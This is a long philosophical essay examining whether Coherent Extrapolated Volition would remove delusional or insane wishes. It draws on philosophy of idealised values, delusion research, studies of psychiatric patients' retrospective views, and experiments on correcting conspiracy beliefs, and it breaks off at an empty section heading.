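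In a later discussion, a critic said there was no good reason to expect much coherence. A defender invited him to hand over all the money in his bank account, since he apparently had no coherent preferences about it. The critic considered this an unfair trick, because his present wish to keep his money didn't show that an idealised version of him would have a single set of values.

I think the defender was right that extrapolation would leave some wishes intact. Most people would presumably want to avoid starvation and agony whatever order they heard the arguments in. This makes CEV more likely to find something worth doing, but it doesn't help much with an insane wish, because the wishes that don't depend on the order are likely to be the ordinary ones. For example, whether a man who hates his neighbours would forgive them may depend on whether he first hears about their childhoods or about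 what they said behind his back.

Another participant suggested limiting the extrapolation. A mind twice as intelligent as yours, with ten times the information and thinking time, might reliably move in the same direction, whereas unlimited thought could end in any of several places. In the same way, a valley seems from far away to have one lowest point, but someone walking along the bottom finds many small hollows. The participant therefore preferred to use CEV only with moderately superhuman resources. This would be enough for the man who drives to the spring because he thinks his tap water contains lead. It works less well for someone who would keep his hatred for the first hundred years of reflection and lose it in the next hundred, because the result would depend on when the extrapolation stopped.

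### Carlsmith's competing selves

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the underlying idea that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He had been inclined to accept it, but had come to doubt that there is a single such version.

He contrasts people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its design. The programmers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that this goal hadn't changed. Human beings have no goal written in one place. They have a jumble of values, habits and beliefs, which idealised reflection is supposed to make coherent. On this theory, a person's true values are whatever the method of reflection produces, so nobody can test the method by checking whether it preserved them.

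Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with full information and a galaxy-sized brain to hold it. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in elaborate patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. It mentions abstract jazz but can't explain why this world is good. When Carlsmith asks whether the machines' computations are conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no, and that it would be a ridiculous mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that he can't see, or has just gone wrong.

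People arguing about Hitler wondered whether extrapolation could make a madman sane, but in Carlsmith's case a reasonable man's extrapolation, galaxy Joe, looks mad to him. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would make the AI cautious about building the mirrors, but Carlsmith couldn't use it to find out whether galaxy Joe was right about Carlsmith's values.

A more ordinary case involves a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. A woman who cares about other people learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and seeing the truth afterwards. She therefore has two idealised selves, one who has read the book and one who hasn't. Requiring full information would favour the self who has read it, but only if being converted by a novel counts as being informed.

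In an online argument about CEV, one commenter raised a similar difficulty by imagining a brain scan of a man who has sincerely held a value all his life. The scan shows that he would care less about the value in some situation he has never been in. He would probably care about it more in other situations, and the commenter saw no reason to prefer the ones that weaken it, though a defender of CEV might say that the scan reveals his true values.

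Carlsmith considers how someone might choose between the possible selves. Facts alone are not enough, because even someone who knew every fact would have to decide whether to trust his calm moods over his angry ones, or how to settle a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake.

CEV relies partly on a person's own wishes about who to become, which is how Yudkowsky removes Fred's plan to murder Steve. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would extrapolate a kinder Harriet. But her wish to be rid of the sadistic desire is also a desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should automatically override the other one. Harriet could instead resolve the conflict by ceasing to be ashamed of her sadism. If both resolutions are equally valid extrapolations of her, CEV filters out the sadism in one and preserves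 it in the other.

One could defend the kinder Harriet by saying that she disowns the sadism but not the shame. That seems right for many people, but some are torn about which traits to disown. A man may sometimes despise his own cruelty but more often despise his softness. People can also prefer a bad method of reflection. Someone with a cherished false belief might want never to hear the evidence against it, and following his wishes would preserve the belief.

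To argue that he wouldn't want this if he were more idealised, one has to say how he should be idealised before he chooses how to be idealised. The resulting self's approval of the method that produced it isn't enough, because that approval is too easy to achieve. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well be grateful for it.

A reader of the essay suggested taking small steps, each approved by the person as he is at that point. He might first rest or get out of danger, then choose the next improvement from there. This rules out the paperclip brainwashing, since he would refuse it at the start. The reader admitted that the method becomes less useful once the obvious problems are fixed, and that even early steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

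Carlsmith allows that the many possible selves may agree on a good deal. Probably few of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A concept can also be useful without being exact. Some people are clearly bald, for example, even though nobody can say how few hairs make someone bald. But where the selves disagree, he thinks a person has to decide how much authority to give each. This may be good advice for Carlsmith, who can think about it and choose. It's harder for an AI to follow on Ray's behalf, because it would have to either let Ray choose with his delusions intact or choose for him.

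### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same difficulty with sane people. Traditional economists judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which they assume are stable. But as Thoma (2020) explains, people often choose differently when a seemingly irrelevant detail of the situation changes. A woman in a canteen might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if she is the best judge of her own interests, her choices don't make clear which option she judges to be better for her.

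Many economists treat some of these choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts her choices. Removing the distortions would then reveal what she wanted all along. They consider this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic. The woman in the canteen, for example, may have no underlying preference between cake and fruit.

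This objection applies to anyone who thinks there is a sane man beneath Hitler's or Ray's insanity. It applies less to Yudkowsky's own description of CEV, because he has Fred learn and grow and doesn't claim that the wiser Fred was there from the start. But Fred could still grow in more than one direction, since the wiser Fred doesn't exist yet.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed the critique's claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that governments should help people to choose instead of trying to satisfy those preferences. He also distinguished his own view from the one under attack. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* that he didn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

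*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of purification, takes its title from a nickname for the perfectly rational people of economic theory. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. An economist can then use the rational agent as a standard for judging the woman's choices, and say that her preferences would have to change to be consistent, without supposing that there is a flawless reasoner inside her.

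This seems a good answer to the psychological complaint, and CEV could use it too. But she would be consistent whether she always took the cake or always took the fruit. To say which she would really prefer, an economist needs something more, such as her wish to lose weight or her enjoyment of cake, and these may conflict as well. Her choices alone may not settle it, because inferring her values from them requires assumptions about how rational she is.

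Infante and his colleagues would rather make it easier for people to choose for themselves. In the canteen, that could mean putting the cake and the fruit side by side. The policy is less attractive for someone whose choices rest on a delusion, because he would get what he asks for, which is what Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid.

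## Why a delusion can survive more information

If a person has a delusion, the AI has to work out what he would ask for without it. The AI could do this in at least three ways. It could give an imagined version of him evidence and let him draw his own conclusions. It could replace his false belief with the true one, regardless of how he would have responded to the evidence. Or it could repair the reasoning that stops him from accepting the evidence.

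All three lead Fred to box B, but they can give different results for a deluded person. People who disagree about whether CEV removes insanity have often assumed different ones without saying so. Loynd, for example, assumed that the AI would replace a person's beliefs with its own. Someone who has watched a patient argue with his doctor may instead imagine a man who learns everything and stays deluded.

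### Capgras delusion and unawareness of paralysis

A person with Capgras delusion, a rare condition, believes that an almost identical impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse or parent. *Strange Beliefs* (Bongiorno, 2020) describes YY, a 20-year-old student whose father came home, found the front door locked and rang the bell. YY phoned the police and said that an impostor was picking the lock and pretending to be her father. Months later, she was still trying to expose him by quizzing him about her life, asking, for example, where she had held her tenth birthday party. She said that her mother and the impostor had murdered her real father so that they could be together.

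Some people with brain damage can't recognise that they are paralysed. The online essay *Bayes for Schizophrenics* mentions a woman who insisted that she could move her left arm. When her doctor pointed out that it wasn't moving, she said it was her daughter's arm, although it was attached to her own shoulder.

The two-factor theory explains such delusions by two separate faults. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2009) sets out the theory mainly for Capgras delusion. A familiar face normally causes a small automatic response in the body, measurable as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Four studies found that people with Capgras delusion respond no more to familiar faces than to strangers'. So a man may recognise his wife's features while his body responds as if he had never met her. He isn't aware of the missing response. According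 to the theory, he is aware only of the conclusion his mind draws from it, that this woman is not his wife.

But some people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes also lack the response, and they identify their families correctly. Coltheart and colleagues infer that deluded patients must also have another impairment that stops them from rejecting the idea once it occurs to them. They think this is a weakened ability to revise beliefs in light of new evidence, and tentatively connect it with damage to the right frontal lobe.

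A patient known as AR believed that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. During a neurological examination, she had ice water run into her left ear, which stimulates the right side of the brain. She then acknowledged that the arm was her own, but two hours later the delusion had returned. The water gave her no new information about the arm, so a lack of information can't have kept her deluded.

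The two-factor theory is probably the orthodox one, as *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* acknowledges while arguing against it. The main criticism is that the second fault may not exist. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, argue that a strange experience and ordinary irrationality are enough to produce a delusion. People with the same experience may simply differ in how far they trust it over what others tell them. Plenty of people without brain damage hold on to beliefs they can see are implausible, such as a woman's belief that her abusive partner loves and respects her.

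Researchers also disagree about the patients who lack the response but have no delusion. Phil Corlett (2019), a critic of the theory, points out that the four patients usually cited had more extensive brain damage than the theory's defenders tend to mention. The damage reached the part of the right frontal lobe that supposedly keeps delusions in check, but the patients weren't deluded. The psychologist Ryan McKay, in *Measles, magic and misidentifications*, thinks this challenge is overstated. Corlett conceded some of McKay's points but said he hadn't changed his mind.

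The dispute affects what the AI would have to correct under CEV. If deluded people have a specific impairment, the AI could fix it and leave the rest of their reasoning alone. But if Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof are right that there is no such impairment, the AI would have to correct a kind of stubbornness that most people have.

### An impostor at odds of ten to one

Some invented numbers show how a man could become convinced by an impostor theory and then stay convinced. Before he has a small stroke, he thinks the odds that an impostor has replaced his wife are 1 to 1,000,000. That evening he sees her and the usual feeling of familiarity is missing. His mind treats this as 10,000,000 times likelier if she is an impostor than if she is his wife. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, he multiplies the two:

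(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10,000,000 = 10.

The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of an impostor, and his arithmetic is correct.

He then makes ten observations. She knows where they met, her ring has the right initials in it, her sister greets her as usual, and so on. Suppose each observation is ten times likelier if she is his wife, even taking the others into account. A sound reasoner would divide the odds by ten each time:

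10 × (1 ÷ 10)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

The odds of an impostor are now 1 to 1,000,000,000, a thousand times lower than before the stroke.

The deluded man explains each observation away by supposing that the impostor has read his wife's diary, stolen her ring and bribed her sister. He now considers each observation just as likely with an impostor as with his wife, so each one multiplies his odds by one, and after ten observations they are still 10 to 1. Another thousand would make no difference if he could explain those away too.

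His mistake is to ignore how unlikely his explanations are. An impostor who had read the diary would know where the couple met, but if only one in ten impostors would have read it, the patient is left with the tenfold reduction he was trying to avoid. *Bayes for Schizophrenics* gives the hypothetical example of a patient whose wife describes their honeymoon in detail, and who concludes that the impostor must be a telepathic alien. That explains everything he has observed, but he ignores how unlikely telepathic aliens are.

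Some suspicion of new evidence is reasonable. Coltheart and colleagues calculate that someone who is 99 per cent sure of the impostor theory might expect to come across strong evidence against it less than 2 per cent of the time, so he would be right to doubt a rumour that such evidence existed. But when he sees the ring for himself and his friends keep telling him who she is, he ought to take that evidence into account. Coltheart and colleagues think that people with Capgras delusion reason properly until this point and then go wrong.

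McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, doubts that deluded patients reason properly. To make the impostor theory the more probable one, Coltheart and colleagues gave it an initial probability of 1 in 100. At that rate, a man who saw his wife once a day would expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay reduced this to about once every ten years, which is still absurdly often, and kept their other figures. The probability of an impostor, given the missing response, was then only 21 per cent, so a sound reasoner would not have adopted the belief. McKay suggests that deluded patients give too little weight to how implausible an idea was to begin with.

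He also finds the order of events hard to believe. The inability to accept new evidence has to begin after the man adopts the delusion, because otherwise he couldn't have accepted the evidence that led to it. But it also has to begin before his family can talk him out of it.

The example above starts from much longer odds than either paper uses, and the man still favors the impostor theory because he treats the missing feeling as such strong evidence. This is hard to justify, because strokes happen and can remove the feeling. If he knew what his own stroke had done, he should expect to feel nothing even when looking at his real wife. The missing feeling would then be almost no evidence of who she was, and the odds would return to about 1 to 1,000,000 before anyone mentioned the ring.

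Explaining his brain damage to him therefore seems the best hope of curing him with information alone. *Bayes for Schizophrenics* reports that its author had never seen a formal study of whether this works, but assumed that somebody must have tried it and failed. A man who thinks his sister-in-law has taken a bribe can think his neurologist has taken one too. The author had met a patient who was sure the CIA was after her. A senior colleague warned against arguing with her, because she would only conclude that her doctor was part of the plot.

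### What the deluded man would want

Suppose the man with the impostor theory wants the police to take the woman away and search for his wife. If the AI only gives the imagined man evidence, he will go on wanting this. Having him think faster might make matters worse. Yudkowsky uses "think faster" to include straightforward extensions of a person's existing ways of thinking, with more neurons or computing power. If the man already tends to explain evidence away, he will get better at it.

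If the AI replaced his belief that the woman isn't his wife, he would have no reason to call the police about her, and the wish would disappear. This also fits the words "knew more", because he can't know that she is his wife while believing that she isn't. But the AI would have to decide how many other beliefs to replace. If it corrected only YY's belief about who her father was, she might recognize him at the front door and still think that her mother had helped to murder him.

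The replacement might not last either. The man would still lack the feeling of familiarity, and if the AI let him think for another year, he might become deluded again, as AR did within two hours. The AI could prevent this by making him unable to doubt that she is his wife, but then he would hold the true belief in much the same way as he held the false one.

If the AI repaired his reasoning, he could look at the ring, listen to his sister-in-law and conclude that the woman was his wife even though she felt like a stranger. This correction would be more stable, and he would understand why he had been wrong, but it would also change more of him. Once he learned to consider how much his explanations assume, he might revise his opinion of his brother, his religion and his choice of career, and some of his other wishes might change as a result.

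The AI would also need to know what to repair. Coltheart and colleagues' account implies that it should restore the man's ability to accept new evidence, while McKay's implies that it should make him give more weight to how likely things were in the first place. Parrott, in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, adds that people with Capgras delusion count too many things as possible, given what they know. An AI with a complete model of the man's brain could presumably find out which account was right about him.

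In *Delusions and Everyday Life*, Lavin and O'Brien doubt that someone who calls his wife an impostor is stating what he takes to be a fact. He may be trying to express a disturbance in how he experiences himself and his relations with others. If they are right, more evidence won't help him. Even with perfect reasoning, he might know that she was his wife, feel nothing for her and still want her to leave. Only restoring the feeling would change that, and a missing feeling is neither a false belief nor a mistake in reasoning.

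### Fred's refusal to consider box B

The Fred who won't consider box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty, is a simpler case. An AI that respected his refusal would give him an empty box, and one that overrode it would violate his firm instructions. Yudkowsky's word "muddled" seems right, because Fred's refusal conflicts with how he would react to getting what he asked for. The AI should therefore give less weight to his request, and could reasonably keep both boxes safe until he is willing to talk. But the fact that Fred is muddled doesn't settle whether he should get box B.

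The man with the impostor theory is muddled too. If the police take the woman away, he will still miss his wife, and if they don't, he will keep complaining about the impostor. Neither outcome will satisfy him while he is deluded, so the AI has a reason to hesitate before acting on what he says.

Other deluded people are satisfied. Bortolotti (2015), in *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia*, quotes a doctor's account of Mr A., a 66-year-old who had heard spirits discussing his activities for over ten years. He considered himself gifted, said that nothing about the experience distressed him, and refused any further appointments. If Mr A. asked for a quiet room to hear the spirits better, he would be pleased to get it. He shows no sign of muddle, although his belief is no better founded than YY's.

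### Whose standards justify the repair

An AI that repairs someone's reasoning needs a standard of good reasoning, and the person's own standard is the easiest to justify. When YY asked her father about her tenth birthday party, she presumably thought only her real father would know the answer. If he answered correctly and she still called him an impostor, she was failing to apply her own test. The man with the impostor theory would probably find the same story ridiculous if a neighbour told it about his own wife. In cases like these, the AI could claim to be helping people reason as they already think they should.

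Making deluded people reason like everyone else would be harder to justify. McKay describes a 1988 experiment in which participants had to guess which of two jars some beads came from. One jar held 85 red beads and 15 yellow, and the other held the reverse. Nearly half of the deluded participants decided after seeing a single bead, and on average they asked for fewer beads than other people did. If the jars are equally likely to start with, one red bead already makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent likely, so deciding that early is less hasty than it looks. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof note that, on one interpretation of such results, deluded people follow the laws of probability more closely than other people, who are too cautious. On that interpretation, an AI that used those laws as its standard might have to correct the healthy participants' reasoning.

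Even if the AI has the right standard, Mr A. may not want it to repair him. His repaired self would learn that nobody had been talking to him for ten years. Bortolotti describes research in which patients with elaborate delusions scored higher on a test of purpose in life than recovered patients, nurses and trainee Anglican priests. Well-being tends to fall as patients begin to doubt their delusions. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* discusses the idea that denying paralysis may protect some people from being overwhelmed by it. But Bortolotti stresses that delusions make most people who have them unhappy.

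The repaired Mr A. arguably still speaks for the original. He has the same memories and cares about the same people, and the original valued the spirits' company because he thought they were there. If the original would have wanted to know that they weren't, the AI is only doing what he would have asked. But he might have preferred never to find out, and that preference may not depend on his delusion, since people without delusions sometimes choose not to hear bad news. In that case, the repaired man knows more than the original but has overridden something the original wanted.

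The repaired man's gratitude doesn't settle this, for the reason Carlsmith gave about the man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips. It would mean more if Mr A. had agreed to the repair beforehand, but asking him would require describing it, and he would no doubt say there was nothing to repair.

### Railton's ideal advisor

A repaired man's wishes for himself may also be bad for the man who is still ill. Once the repaired man understands that the woman is his wife, he will want to go home to her. If the AI grants this wish to the actual man, he will be living with someone he believes is an impostor. *Bayes for Schizophrenics* mentions a patient who became so upset by the supposed deception that he murdered his wife.

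The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in two papers of 1986, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. Like Brandt, he relied on what a person would want with full and vivid information. But he asked what the informed person would want his actual self to want, not what the informed person would want for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus needn't be thirsty himself to want this, because he is advising someone who is.

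The deluded man's informed self could likewise advise separate bedrooms and a good neurologist, knowing that the actual man will still be frightened of his wife. That advice seems a better basis for helping him than either his present wish or what he would want if he recovered. Yudkowsky's phrase "what Fred would want" can be read this way, though the AI would have to ask the extrapolated Fred the question in the right way.

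### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

Asking for advice doesn't help if informing the advisor has ruined his judgement. David Sobel raised this problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To advise someone on how to live, the advisor has to know what the possible lives would be like, and Sobel thought he would need to experience them because descriptions wouldn't be enough.

An advisor can't fully experience a person's possible lives by living them one after another. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, may be never having known any other way of life, and an advisor who had already spent thirty years in New York couldn't experience that. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw no good reason to trust the resulting person. Suddenly remembering hundreds of incompatible lives might drive him mad,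 so an AI that used this method to remove someone's insanity could cause a different kind.

Sobel also worried that an advisor who stayed sane might conclude that his actual self would be better off dead. The advisor would have experienced far richer lives than his actual self could ever have, and might see that self's life much as many of us see life after severe brain damage. Out of sincere concern, he could want his actual self to die.

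Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that no single person could take in all the information. How a life seems to someone depends partly on their character. A shy woman who tried a politician's life would mostly discover how unpleasant it is for a shy person. She would have to become bolder to appreciate it as a politician does, and might then be unable to appreciate her earlier quiet life. No character is suited to appreciating every life, so there may be no standpoint from which anyone could be fully informed.

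Rosati also asked why the actual woman should care what this advisor thinks. If learning so much has changed the advisor's character, she may be no more qualified to speak for the woman than a well-informed stranger. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about Fred, a hunter-gatherer in one of his examples who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education, and would reject many of his people's beliefs, before he could say how to program an AI. Yudkowsky wondered whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become.

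One reply is that an advisor doesn't need to know everything. To help the deluded man, he needs to know who the woman is, what the stroke did and how the man will feel if she stays, but not what it is like to be Amish. An advisor who has learned only those three things is still recognisably the same man, and he has no reason to think his actual self would be better off dead. But somebody has to decide which information is relevant. This is easy when a man has mistaken his wife for an impostor, but harder when someone is choosing between ways of life.

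The AI could also consult several advisors, each of whom knows some of the possible lives well, so that no single advisor would have to combine incompatible characters. But a shy advisor and a bold one may disagree, and the AI would then need a way to resolve the disagreement.

Defenders of Railton can answer Sobel's worry about death by insisting that the advisor's knowledge be vivid. If the advisor fully understands what the actual person's life is like from the inside, he should know how much that person enjoys it, however limited it now seems to the advisor. This may be enough for most people. But it doesn't prove that the advisor would give that enjoyment as much weight as the person does, since the advisor also remembers what he is missing.

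Yudkowsky's rule about distance gives the AI some protection here, because the AI would give little weight to an advisor who recommended death for reasons his actual self couldn't follow. The rule would also limit what the AI did for Mr A. He wouldn't readily agree that the spirits are imaginary, so the AI would be slow to cure him on his repaired self's advice. It would be quicker to heed a warning, such as his repaired self's objection if the spirits told him to give away his house.

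## What people want after their errors are corrected

Mr A.'s repaired self is imaginary, but many real people recover from a psychosis, learn that a theory they believed is false, or find that their choices contradict each other. Researchers have asked some of them what they want afterwards. If odd wishes usually disappeared along with the errors, that would support the hopeful view of CEV. A wish that stayed might never have depended on the error, or the correction might not have gone far enough.

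### Patients who regained the capacity to decide

Psychiatrists sometimes treat people against their will, expecting them to be glad of it later. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you theory", and it resembles CEV because the doctor acts on what the patient would want with a clearer mind. Unlike CEV, it makes a prediction that researchers can check by asking patients a month later whether they are glad they were treated.

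*Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (Owen et al., 2009) reports interviews with 200 newly admitted patients at the Maudsley Hospital in London. The researchers judged that 115 of them lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment, which was either taking medication or staying in hospital. To have capacity, a patient had to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applied to him, reason about it and express a choice, but his doctors didn't have to agree with that choice.

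The researchers interviewed 94 of the 115 patients again, either at discharge or after a month. Thirty-five had regained capacity, and 29 of them (83 per cent) said the doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the 59 who hadn't, 49 could answer the question, and 20 of those (41 per cent) approved.

As the hopeful view predicts, approval was much more common among patients whose reasoning had recovered (83 per cent) than among those whose reasoning had not (41 per cent). Even among the 21 who had regained capacity after being legally detained, 17 agreed that the decisions had been right for them and only two disagreed. Nearly everyone who had regained capacity also thought that doctors should be able to decide for some people with mental health problems, which suggests they weren't just relieved that things had turned out well.

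But the test of capacity may have helped produce this result. A man who still denies that he is ill may fail to appreciate how the information applies to him, so the researchers could count him as lacking capacity. If he also thinks the doctors were wrong, the group whose approval matters most then excludes someone who disapproves. Some people can surely accept that they were ill and still object to their treatment, but the test makes it harder for someone who disagrees with his doctors about the illness itself to count as recovered.

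Thirty-five people is also a small group, so the true rate of approval among similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 per cent.

*Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, by Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, covered many more patients but didn't test their capacity. The researchers interviewed 2,326 people admitted against their will to hospitals in eleven European countries, and later asked them to rate the admission from "entirely wrong" to "entirely right". After a month, 55 per cent rated it on the "right" side of the scale. After three months, 63 per cent did, although 13 per cent rated it "entirely wrong".

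These figures may be consistent with Owen's 83 per cent, though they look much less encouraging. Of Owen's recovered and unrecovered patients combined, 49 of the 84 who answered approved, or 58 per cent. Priebe's patients may have included a similar mixture of people who could now think clearly and people who couldn't. The comparison is rough because some of Owen's patients had entered hospital without legal compulsion.

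### Gratitude, drop-out and changed values

A patient who approves of his admission hasn't necessarily changed his mind. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said after arriving that they wanted to be in hospital. If the same was true elsewhere, many of the patients who later approved had agreed from the beginning, and the percentages overstate how many changed their minds.

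We also don't know what the missing patients thought. Priebe and colleagues interviewed only about half of the eligible patients, and another 713 had dropped out by three months. The overall approval rate would fall from 63 to 44 per cent if all 713 disapproved, and rise to 74 per cent if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, because the patients who stayed resembled the rest in age, diagnosis and severity of symptoms. But someone who hated the hospital has a reason to avoid a researcher who wants to talk about it.

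Drop-out is worse over longer periods. In an English study that the Norwegian article summarises, researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients and reached 396 of them after a year. Of the involuntary patients interviewed then, 40 per cent thought their admission had been justified. Priebe and colleagues had found approval of 45 per cent after one month and 50 per cent after three in a group of 20 English hospitals. If approval came only from clearer thinking, it should have kept rising as people recovered, though the people interviewed after a year may have differed from those interviewed earlier.

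Patients may also say what they think the staff want to hear, especially if they hope to go home sooner. Owen's interviewer told them that he was independent of the clinical team and that their answers wouldn't affect its decisions. That probably helped, but a patient who has just spent a month on a locked ward may not believe him.

Sincere gratitude is harder to interpret. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interviews with patients, quotes one who compared the hospital to a mother taking over and said it was the first time she had been cared for. She seems genuinely grateful, but for being looked after. She might have felt the same about anyone who took her in and treated her kindly, even if they had corrected none of her beliefs.

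Patients whom the staff treated badly are less likely to approve of their admission afterwards. A man can know that he was psychotic and still think that nobody should have held him down. At three months, approval ranged from 46 per cent in one country to 86 per cent in another, and differences remained after Priebe and colleagues allowed for diagnosis and symptoms. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which seems to draw on many of the same patients, reports that 58 per cent of those who received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 65 per cent of the others.

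Katsakou found objections like this among patients who said their admission was wrong. They thought less coercive help could have dealt with their problems, and they saw the hospital's treatment of them as an unjust attack on their autonomy. Some may have been mistaken about whether less coercive help would have worked, but someone who cares more about his freedom than his safety might object even if he knew it wouldn't have worked.

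Other patients apparently kept the original error, so they can't tell us what they would want without it. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine people with schizophrenia as they left a Danish hospital. The interviewer also read their medical charts and asked them to respond to what other people had written about them. None of the nine thought the admission had been entirely necessary. They said they had been angry, stressed or perfectly well, not psychotic.

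Treatment may also change what a person values. Suppose a woman in a manic episode wants to sell her flat and sail around the world. After a month on medication, she is glad that her sister stopped her. She may have realised that she can't sail, in which case her wish depended on a false belief. Or the medication may have reduced her appetite for adventure, so that she is now grateful for the same reason a cautious person would be. She would tell a researcher that the doctors were right in either case, so her answer wouldn't show which change had occurred.

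For CEV, the first woman is a better example of knowledge removing a wish, while the second has changed slightly as a person. It would help to know what the second woman thought of adventure before she was ill. If she had spent twenty years planning quiet holidays, the mania probably produced the wish and the treatment restored her. If she had always wanted to sail, the medication may have removed a good ambition, even if her sister saved her from a bad plan. None of these studies compared patients' values before the illness with their values after it.

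### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The effect of information is easier to isolate in an experiment than in a hospital. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to each person's theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent and was still lower two months later.

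These people were much easier to correct than the patient AR, who within two hours went back to thinking that her arm was her mother's. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. Costello and his colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to correct believers had failed because the evidence wasn't good enough or didn't address each person's reasons for believing. If so, "knew more" could help a lot with people who are wrong about the world but can still weigh what someone tells them.

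A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, investigated why the conversations worked. It varied important features of the conversation across eight versions of the study, with 1,297 participants in total. The effect persisted through most of these changes, so it is less likely to have depended on a single presentation technique.

After a 20 per cent fall in belief, someone who had been 80 per cent sure that the government faked the Moon landings would, on average, still be 64 per cent sure. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves you hungry, and thought that the longings behind the belief remained.

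If Sutton is right, people who lost one theory might simply look for another. The results count against this to some extent, because the conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Costello and colleagues also report that the conversations changed what people intended to do in connection with such theories, so some wishes changed along with the beliefs. But a man who stops planning to go to a protest because he doubts the theory behind it has changed his mind about a means, and he may be as keen as ever to see powerful people humiliated.

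*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, is the closest case to the argument about Hitler. As the title indicates, conversations with an AI also weakened beliefs that have fed hatred of Jews for centuries. How much correcting these beliefs would reduce the hatred depends on whether the hatred came from the beliefs or led people to adopt them.

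### When the facts change and the preference doesn't

Research on immigration gives some support to the second possibility. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and those with higher estimates tend to like immigrants less. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) describes seven survey experiments that tested whether learning the true number makes people friendlier to immigration. People who received the correct figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes hardly changed.

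Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may cause their wrong estimates, rather than the reverse. Someone who resents immigrants may notice them more and so overestimate how many there are. If so, the person's preference doesn't depend on the false belief, and an AI that corrected the belief would change nothing else.

But the experiments don't show that opposition to immigration would survive full information. A woman may want less immigration because she thinks immigrants lower wages, commit more crime and refuse to learn English. She could be right or wrong about each of these, but learning the number of immigrants would give her little evidence about any of them, so she would keep most of her reasons. To find out whether her preference depends on her beliefs, researchers would have to discover which beliefs she relies on and correct every false one.

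### What former believers keep

People who leave a religion have usually revised many connected beliefs, often over several years, so their change is closer to the kind CEV would involve. The earlier argument over whether atheists still want anyone in hell relied on impressions, but the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues have compared current believers, former believers and people who were never religious. In *Religious Residue* (2021), they found that former believers tended to differ from both other groups, and kept some religious feelings and habits after they stopped identifying as religious.

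*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) found a similar residue in moral concerns, and found that it faded with time. So a man who no longer believes in God may still care about purity or obedience to authority, though perhaps less each year.

This supports neither side completely. If those concerns had depended only on his belief in God, they should have disappeared with it, as Fred's request for box A does, and if they had been quite independent of it, they should not have faded. Brandt's theory explains the pattern better than either view, because it treats many values as old associations that facts can weaken only through repetition. A former believer gets a lot of that repetition by living for years in a world he no longer thinks God is watching.

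His new friends may also explain some of the fading. If values fade this slowly, the values the AI found in a new atheist would depend on how many years of his future it imagined. Caring about purity is also much milder than wanting unbelievers to burn, so the research gives only indirect evidence about the wishes that worried people in the original argument.

### Choices that break a person's own rules

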